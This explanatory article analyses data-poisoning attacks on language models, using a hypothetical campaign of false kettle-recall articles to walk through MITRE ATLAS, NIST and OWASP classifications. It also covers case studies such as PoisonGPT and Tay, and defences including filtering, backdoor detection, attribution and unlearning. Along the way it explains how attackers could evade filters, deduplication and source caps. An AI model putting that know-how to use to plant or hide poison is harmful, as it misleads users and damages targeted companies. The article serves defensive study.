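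The tactics for the first entry come from PromptRiskDB, a third-party database with a copy of an earlier version. The tactics for the others come from comparing each entry's wording with MITRE's descriptions of the tactics. Resource Development means preparing what an attack needs, and AI Attack Staging means tailoring the attack to the target model. Persistence means keeping a foothold in a system, and MITRE gives poisoned training data as an example of what an attacker might leave behind. Impact covers disruption and damage.

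An incident report may list several of these entries for a single attack. Suppose someone alters a public collection of questions and answers and uploads it to a dataset site. The upload falls under T0115.000, and a developer's use of the collection falls under T0010.002. The manipulated text falls under T0020, and the model that learns from it falls under T0018.000.

Erode Dataset Integrity differs from the other techniques in that it aims to make a dataset less useful and less trusted. Tools that feed machine-generated nonsense to AI crawlers have a similar aim. Tarnwick's rival wants the opposite, because the false recall can spread only if developers keep trusting the corpus.

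Older reports may also cite T0019, which is missing from the July 2026 release. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* defines T0019 as poisoning training data and putting it in a public location, either as a new dataset or as an altered version of an existing one. T0115.000 now covers this, alongside separate entries for poisoned models and poisoned tools for AI agents. The maturity rating is the same as in PromptRiskDB's *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, a copy of the old entry.

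The realized ratings for T0020 and T0010.002 are not evidence that planted web pages have changed a deployed chatbot. T0020 covers image classifiers and malware detectors as well as chatbots, and one real attack on any of them would justify the rating. T0010.002 also covers datasets that carry ordinary malware, which is unrelated to false claims. Poison AI Model, which comes closest to describing a changed fact, is rated only as demonstrated.

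### From hidden triggers to targeted errors

The earlier version of MITRE's T0020, *Poison Training Data*, described poisoning as a way to embed vulnerabilities that are later activated by inputs with a backdoor trigger. This description excluded cases without a trigger, such as the Tarnwick recall.

MITRE last revised the entry on 31 July 2026. It now lists four possible effects: targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, worse performance, and backdoors. A false recall is a targeted error, and a planted preference for one brand is biased behaviour. According to the entry, the effect may persist after the poisoned data is no longer accessible.

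The clearest description of topic-level poisoning is in a different entry, Poison AI Model, where MITRE notes that a change may affect only "targeted topics, concepts, or facts" in a generative model. That entry groups training on poisoned data with direct editing of the weights, though the two require very different access.

The ATLAS entry for adding a trigger to a model's input, Insert Backdoor Trigger (T0043.004), applies only to predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or score things. So the trigger phrases in the language-model experiments have no obvious entry, although T0020 covers the poisoning that makes them work.

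### Classifying the Tarnwick recall

Suppose Tarnwick's rival publishes 60 articles about the invented recall on its own websites, and some of them end up in a developer's corpus. ATLAS has an entry that at least partly fits each step:

1. The rival writes the articles and builds the websites. This is Develop Capabilities (T0017), whose examples include setting up websites with adversarial information. Buying domain names for the purpose would be Acquire Infrastructure: Domains (T0008.002).
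2. The rival publishes the articles. The nearest entry is T0115.000, on poisoned datasets.
3. A crawler saves the articles, and a developer uses the crawl. This is the data branch of AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010.002), which includes public datasets that many developers rely on.
4. The developer trains a model on the articles, which is where Training Data Poisoning (T0020) takes effect.
5. The model now says that Tarnwick recalled its kettles. This is Poison AI Model (T0018.000), with a change limited to one fact.
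6. Customers lose trust in Tarnwick. This is External Harms (T0048), and specifically Reputational Harm (T0048.001).

The second step fits worst because the rival puts sixty articles on the web without offering them as a dataset. Common Crawl later makes them part of one, along with billions of other pages. Stage Capabilities (T0079), which covers putting prepared material online, is a reasonable alternative, but its examples are poisoned datasets, malicious models and prompt injections, none of which describes a false news article.

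The rival also doesn't need to do anything more for steps three to five to happen, and may not learn for a year or more whether they did. An investigator who finds the websites has evidence for only the first two steps. Evidence for the third would be finding the articles in a developer's corpus, and evidence for the fifth would be a change in the model's answer with search switched off.

For the Pravda network, the available evidence stops partway through step three, with the pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

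It is unclear who the victim is in the last step. MITRE describes External Harms as the result of attackers abusing their access to a victim's system, but the rival has no such access. The system belongs to the AI developer, but most of the damage falls on Tarnwick, which may have no connection with the developer.

### Claims that stay outside the weights

AI Agent Context Poisoning (T0080) changes the context, the text that an agent's language model receives when it produces an answer. Although the name sounds similar to training-data poisoning, the technique does not change the training data. MITRE describes two forms, both at the demonstrated level.

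In the first form, the attacker tampers with a chatbot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. A web page could contain a hidden instruction to remember that Tarnwick's kettles are dangerous. The chatbot might then repeat the warning to that user for months, but not to other users, whose memories are separate. In the second form, the attacker puts malicious instructions into a conversation, where they affect everything that follows. If several people share the conversation, as in a workplace chat channel, one message can affect the answers they all receive.

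Retrieval poisoning has its own entry, RAG Poisoning (T0070), also at the demonstrated level. It covers planted documents that contain either false information or instructions, so an article about the recall would qualify if it reached a chatbot's document store.

The classification is less clear for an agent that searches the web with a tool. Planting false information in a search index the tool relies on can count as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099). But if the agent reads the page directly from the attacker's website, MITRE suggests that Drive-by Compromise (T0078) may apply instead. That entry mainly describes pages that carry instructions or malicious code, and a false article contains neither.

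The same article can therefore belong under T0020, T0070, T0099 or T0078, depending on how it reached the chatbot. An analyst who has only a screenshot of the answer can't tell which one applies.

### Did the case studies involve training data?

Several ATLAS case studies involve poisoning or the means to carry it out, but training data played a different part in each.

The best-known incident is Tay Poisoning. MITRE names users of the 4chan message board as the attackers and says Tay's machine learning let conversations influence it directly. By that account, the users' tweets served as training data, though it remains uncertain how much Tay learned from them and how much it merely repeated.

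In a July 2023 exercise called PoisonGPT, researchers at Mithril Security, a French company, edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They used a method called ROME, which overwrites a single association, and did not plant any training text. They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

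To a user, PoisonGPT would look just like a case of triggerless poisoning, because an ordinary question gets a false answer and most other answers stay the same. But the researchers altered the model itself and never touched its original training data, so checking that data would not reveal the change. PoisonGPT could mislead only people who used that copy of the model, whereas text planted in a corpus can affect the developer's own version and everyone who uses it. PoisonGPT belongs under Poison AI Model and the entry for publishing poisoned models (T0115.001).

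The split-view attack targets training data by exploiting expired domains in lists of web addresses. MITRE classes it as an exercise and says that enough domains were for sale to poison ten popular datasets. Carlini and colleagues served no poisoned images, so they showed that the datasets could be poisoned but did not change what any model learned.

Another incident, VirusTotal Poisoning, dates from 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to produce many variants of a single file, then submitted them to a popular virus-sharing platform. Some of the variants did not run, but they still counted as part of the ransomware family. A malware detector trained on these samples could learn the wrong patterns. MITRE's summary does not report that any detector was trained on them, so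 the incident may not have affected any model.

In the Clearview AI case, also from 2020, a configuration error let an outside researcher into the facial-recognition company's private code repository, which contained keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE points out that an attacker with access to training data could make a model misidentify people, but does not mention any altered data in its summary.

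Tay is therefore the only one of these five cases in which a deployed chatbot may have learned from hostile text, and users sent that text to the bot directly. None of the five shows web pages changing a language model's answers.

### NIST and OWASP

Two other widely used classifications, from NIST and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), divide the subject differently. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy is AI 100-2 E2025. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes lists of major software security risks, and its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes LLM04:2025, Data and Model Poisoning.

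| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Where a triggerless false claim falls |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | The attacker's purpose and method at each stage | Training Data Poisoning, with the changed answer under Poison AI Model |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | The type of AI system and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge | Data poisoning that damages the integrity of the model's output |
| OWASP LLM04:2025 | Types of risk to an application | Data and Model Poisoning, as a planted bias |

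NIST distinguishes poisoning attacks by their goal. Unlike availability poisoning, an integrity attack makes a model produce the particular wrong output that the attacker wants. NIST's category of targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output for a few chosen inputs, is close to the Tarnwick case, but NIST defines it for predictive AI, where an input might be one photograph. A question about Tarnwick's recall history can be worded in many ways, and the false claim may also affect answers to questions that never mention a recall. For generative AI, NIST classifies data poisoning as a supply chain attack.

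OWASP's category, LLM04, is the broadest of the three. It covers tampering with pretraining data, fine-tuning data, embeddings (numerical representations of text that many search systems use) and the model itself. PoisonGPT, a false article in a corpus and some kinds of retrieval poisoning could all count as LLM04. This breadth is convenient for a company listing the risks to its chatbot, but a count of LLM04 incidents would be a poor measure of how often planted text changes a model's weights.

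The ATLAS and NIST definitions of poisoning both require an adversary, so neither clearly covers the probable influence of Chinese state media on chatbots or the accidental spread of the term "vegetative electron microscopy".

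## What can developers do against it?

Developers can block particular routes that planted text takes into a corpus, and they can screen a chatbot's answers in fields where the facts are agreed. But the methods tested so far don't reliably find a planted claim that reads like ordinary text, or remove it from a trained model. Several of the more promising ideas haven't been tested yet.

### Protecting the sources

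Some defences check that a file hasn't changed since the dataset's makers collected it. Cryptographic hashes do this for image datasets, although they also reject many harmless changes. They can't help if a page was already false when the crawler first saved it, because the false text will match its hash.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the Wikipedia snapshots that developers train on, one of which is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. The snapshot software currently copies them in a fixed order over nearly a day, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article. A random order would prevent this. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a false edit would have only about a 10% chance (2.5/24) of still being in the article when the software copied it.

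The other proposal is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. A one-day delay would let editors undo 90% of vandalism in time, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

These figures come from calculations on past edits, not from a trial, and they describe Wikipedia as a whole. If nobody looks at the article on a small kettle maker for weeks, a day's delay achieves nothing. An attacker could also keep repeating the edit from new accounts.

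The rest of the web has no trusted original copy to check against and no editors who review every change. Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement between sites, for example by accepting an image caption only if it appears on many of them. That could backfire for text on obscure subjects. If one trade magazine correctly reports that Tarnwick has never recalled a kettle, and the rival has claimed the opposite on 60 websites, a rule based on agreement would favour the false claim.

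### Treating comments and sources differently

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the way developers process web pages, none of which they tested:

- **Separate handling of comments.** The extraction software could delete comments or put them through stricter filters than the main text.
- **Attention to where text comes from.** Developers could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account.
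- **Comparison of page versions.** Developers could compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

Deleting comments should work best against this kind of attack. In the HalfLife analysis, 71.9% of planted comments survived extraction, and almost none would if the extraction software recognised every comment. But deletion would also discard a lot of useful discussion. Giving less weight to pages that accept comments without an account would affect less text. If 3.4% of pages have comments and 23% of those don't require an account, the rule would apply to only about 0.8% of crawled pages. Comparing versions of a page would flag every genuine new comment along with the planted ones, and it wouldn't work on new pages, which have no earlier version.

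Website owners could also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, or using moderation tools that spot repetitive comments. WordPress, a program for running websites, appeared on 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted, and on about 79% of those with open forms. A safer default setting in WordPress could therefore protect many sites at once. But none of these measures affects articles that attackers publish on their own websites.

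Deduplication, which is already standard, removes extra copies of a planted article. But it misses a claim that the attacker has reworded for each site, and a language model makes rewording easy.

A developer could also limit how many texts on a subject it accepts from one source. In the Tarnwick example, two of the 20 texts that discuss recalls give the false answer. If the rival put 60 false articles on one website and the developer accepted at most three per site, the claim share of the false answer would be 5/23, or about 22%, instead of 77.5%. If the rival spread the articles evenly over 20 websites, the limit would exclude none of them. The Pravda network already has 182 domains and subdomains, and Waight and colleagues found most of their matches with Chinese state media outside known government and news domains.

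### Filters and the base-rate problem

A filter that recognised planted text directly would make many of these measures unnecessary. A common idea is to look for text with high perplexity, meaning text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict. This works for gibberish but can miss false claims written in fluent prose.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested whether three automatic detectors could spot text planted in posts that AI research tools retrieve from the web. The test compared 300 ordinary posts with 300 that had planted text added. Each detector's score was how often it would rank a random poisoned post as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and all three detectors scored below 0.68. The planted text was also more predictable than the ordinary posts, so a filter that removed hard-to-predict text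 would have discarded genuine posts and kept the poison. The experiment concerned retrieval, but fluent text would cause the same problem in a training corpus.

An attack would be hard to identify even with a much better filter, because planted documents are so rare. Suppose a corpus contains 1 billion clean documents and 250 planted ones. A filter that catches 90% of the planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag 225 planted documents and about 10 million clean ones. The table shows how this changes with a more precise filter, assuming a reviewer needs one minute per document.

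| Clean documents wrongly flagged | Clean documents to review | Planted share of flagged documents | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 1 in 44,000 | 167,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 1 in 445 | 1,670 hours |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 20 hours |

At the 1% rate, the review would take one person working full time about 80 years. Reviewers would also have to recognise planted documents, and a short article about a kettle recall contains few signs that it was planted.

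Deleting everything the filter flags is much more practical. This removes 1% of the corpus, which is small compared with what Olmo 3's developers already discard. It would leave 25 planted documents, probably too few for a backdoor, since 100 failed to create one at every model size Souly and colleagues tested.

Planting a false claim about an obscure subject takes fewer documents. The same filter would reduce the rival's 60 articles to six and the claim share from 77.5% to 8/26, or 31%. To regain a majority, the rival would have to get about 170 articles as far as the filter, ten times the 17 needed without it, so the filter makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The filter could help the attacker if it tended to remove accurate articles on the same subject, for example because they also mention recalls and fires.

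A developer who suspects a particular claim has far fewer texts to check. A search of the corpus for texts about Tarnwick's recall history would find 80, of which 60 are planted, and the developer could read them all in an afternoon.

### Testing a finished model

A company that uses somebody else's model usually can't search the data it was trained on. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) examined what such a company could learn from the model alone. They built about 800 backdoored models by fine-tuning six existing models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the tester can inspect the weights and knows which kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison.

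Their most successful test was also the simplest. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list. A real tester's list might not include it, especially if it was a phrase of several words.

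A high rank doesn't always indicate a trigger, either. One poisoned model was supposed to label harmful prompts as unsafe, but 97% of the random tokens made it label them as safe. Three automated methods that searched for a trigger instead of working through a list found only strings that overcame the models' safeguards in general. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model with such weak safeguards is suspicious anyway, and a sensible company might reject it without knowing the cause.

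One of their attacks is close to triggerless poisoning. They trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, with no special word in the prompt. In the strongest version for each model, 55% to 100% of replies that discussed him were negative, and at most 3% of replies to other prompts showed the effect. The researchers call this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a tester who doesn't already suspect the target can't find it by searching for odd tokens.

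Anyone who suspects a particular target can ask the model about it. Without a suspected target, a tester would need a list of every person, company and disputed fact that somebody might want to lie about, along with the right answers. The people affected are better placed to notice. Tarnwick knows that it has never recalled a kettle, and it can ask each new chatbot whether it has, with search switched off.

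General benchmarks are again of limited help in detecting poisoning. Most of the backdoored models' average scores were within about 2.5% of those of clean models. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10% in models trained to be negative, and Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts. However, they measured the shifts against matched clean models, which the tester they imagine doesn't have. They also planted the attacks during fine-tuning, with poison making up 1% to 10% of the examples, so a claim planted during pretraining could affect scores less.

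### Tracing an answer to its source

A developer with the training data can try to find out which texts caused a false answer. They can start by searching the data for the claim, but this doesn't show which of the matching texts affected the answer. Without retraining the model, influence methods try to estimate how much the answer would change if a particular text had counted for more or less in training.

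*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that can trace a model's error to individual words in its training data, such as one false fact in a long article. To create known cases to trace, the researchers fine-tuned three models on data with planted errors. One of these errors, which replaced Canada with Korea, appeared in 78% to 80% of tests of the poisoned models and in no tests of the clean ones. The method needs one backward pass, the calculation used to adjust a model's weights, for each training text. This is practical for a fine-tuning dataset, but for the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3, it would mean repeating much of the work of training.

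Influence estimates can also be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that, in large language models, they sometimes only weakly match what happens when developers remove the texts or change their weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their accusation. If Tarnwick blamed its rival based on one influence score, the rival could reasonably ask for a second method, though neither method could establish who wrote the text or why.

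### Removing a claim from the weights

The surest remedy is to delete the planted texts and retrain the model, which is expensive and works only if the developer finds enough of them. If a developer found 40 of the rival's 60 articles and retrained without them, 22 of the remaining 40 texts (55%) would still report a recall. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) note that backdoors can likewise return after retraining because of poison that nobody identified.

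Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Developers first took an interest in it for privacy, where they know exactly which records to remove. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that the methods are not "ready for prime time" and currently offer little advantage over retraining. According to *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", the methods in that evaluation often failed to remove the poison's effects even when given the exact set of poisoned samples. A developer who has found only some of the planted texts would probably do worse.

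The critique also explains that poison is a hard case because the attacker wanted to change the model's behaviour, and that change can remain after the model stops reciting the planted text. A chatbot might stop reciting the rival's articles but still advise against buying a Tarnwick kettle.

Unlearning has had mixed results in image classifiers. *MUBox* (2025) found that its success varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting, again assuming that the owner had already identified the poison. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for cases where the owner knows only part of the poison, and it reduced the average accuracy lost to unlearning from 5.68% to 1.41%. But an image with a small added patch is a much more distinct target than an opinion about a carmaker, so these results may not carry over to triggerless poisoning.

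Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network in the hope that the planted behaviour depends on only a few of them. Removing half of the attention heads, components that relate tokens to one another, cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three-quarters of their original score on the MMLU exam. Pruning did not work for negative tone. Removing 90% of a network lowered its exam score to the level of guessing, but its negative replies became more common. A general slant may be spread through a model as widely as its other knowledge.

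Training on accurate statements is easier, but the capital-city experiments showed that a model can go back to giving the right answer and still make the wrong decisions.

### Screening the answers

A developer who can't repair the weights can check what the model writes. Alber and colleagues did this for medicine with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their tool compares a model's medical statements with those links and flags statements that don't match. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press summary of the work, describes this as promising because the check is independent of the model.

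Bad items are also much more common among a poisoned model's answers than in its training corpus. TechSpot reported that over 7% of the answers from Alber and colleagues' vaccine-poisoned model contained incorrect information. Suppose a screen had the same error rates as the corpus filter above, catching 90% of bad items and wrongly flagging 1% of good ones. If 70 out of 1,000 answers were wrong, the screen would flag 63 of those and about nine correct answers. Nearly nine in ten flagged answers would be wrong, whereas only one in 44,000 items flagged in the corpus would be bad.

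A screen of this kind also works whether the error came from poisoning, a bad search result or hallucination. But it can check only what its database covers. A graph of drugs and diseases won't catch advice that leaves out an urgent warning, and it may flag a new treatment that hasn't been added to the graph yet. The planted claim stays in the weights, so anyone who runs the model without the screen still gets it.

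The method can work only in a field where experts agree on the facts and someone keeps a record of them. A screen might be able to look up Tarnwick's kettles in an official register of product recalls, but no such register could settle whether Citroën is better than Renault.

### What do ATLAS and the developers say?

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also lists mitigations and the stages of a system's life at which they apply. For the Clearview AI case, MITRE recommends ordinary security precautions such as giving people only the access they need, requiring a second login step, and monitoring and auditing systems. These would make it harder for an intruder to alter a stored corpus, or for a contractor to slip false answers into fine-tuning data unnoticed. They would not stop Tarnwick's rival, who doesn't need access to the developer's systems.

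Open projects such as Olmo 3 provide the most detailed public accounts of how developers screen pretraining data. Olmo 3's filters don't check whether a statement is true. Graf and colleagues observe that current pipelines mostly evaluate whole documents and don't separate a page's own text from what visitors add. Publishing the filters lets attackers test text against them, though this didn't help much in the HalfLife analysis.

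Commercial developers generally don't release their corpora, so outsiders can't check what their filters remove. They do take the threat seriously. Anthropic helped run the 250-document experiment, and Hughes and colleagues cite the company's February 2026 risk report as evidence that model providers worry about data poisoning. However, this concern doesn't show which defences developers use.

### Who decides the right balance?

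All the checks on truth fail if the planted text is accurate. Suppose the rival publishes 60 articles, each about a different customer who really did scald himself with a Tarnwick kettle. Other makers' customers have such accidents too, but nobody has written about them. A model trained on the articles could easily learn that Tarnwick's kettles are unusually dangerous, even though a fact-checker would have passed all 60.

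To catch this, a developer would have to notice what the corpus leaves out. Accident statistics could show whether Tarnwick's kettles have a worse record than its competitors'. But people disagree about which facts matter in a territorial dispute or a government's record, so developers have no neutral mix of facts to measure a slant against.

Developers already decide which accounts a model sees most often, even if they don't think of it that way. Olmo 3's developers did so when they favoured some topics and repeated high-scoring pages. Leaving the web's proportions alone is also a choice, and it favours whoever publishes most and lets crawlers in. Giving every side equal space would be worse for settled facts, because a baseless rumour about a recall would then make up half of the text about it.

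A developer could instead give more weight to reliable sources, but someone has to rank them. A company that does so alone takes on a political role in every country where people use its chatbot. A regulator would have more authority, but some governments would benefit from the slant. The problem is worst in less widely used languages, where Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text. If a government controls most of what is online in a language, a developer may not have enough independent writing to restore any balance.
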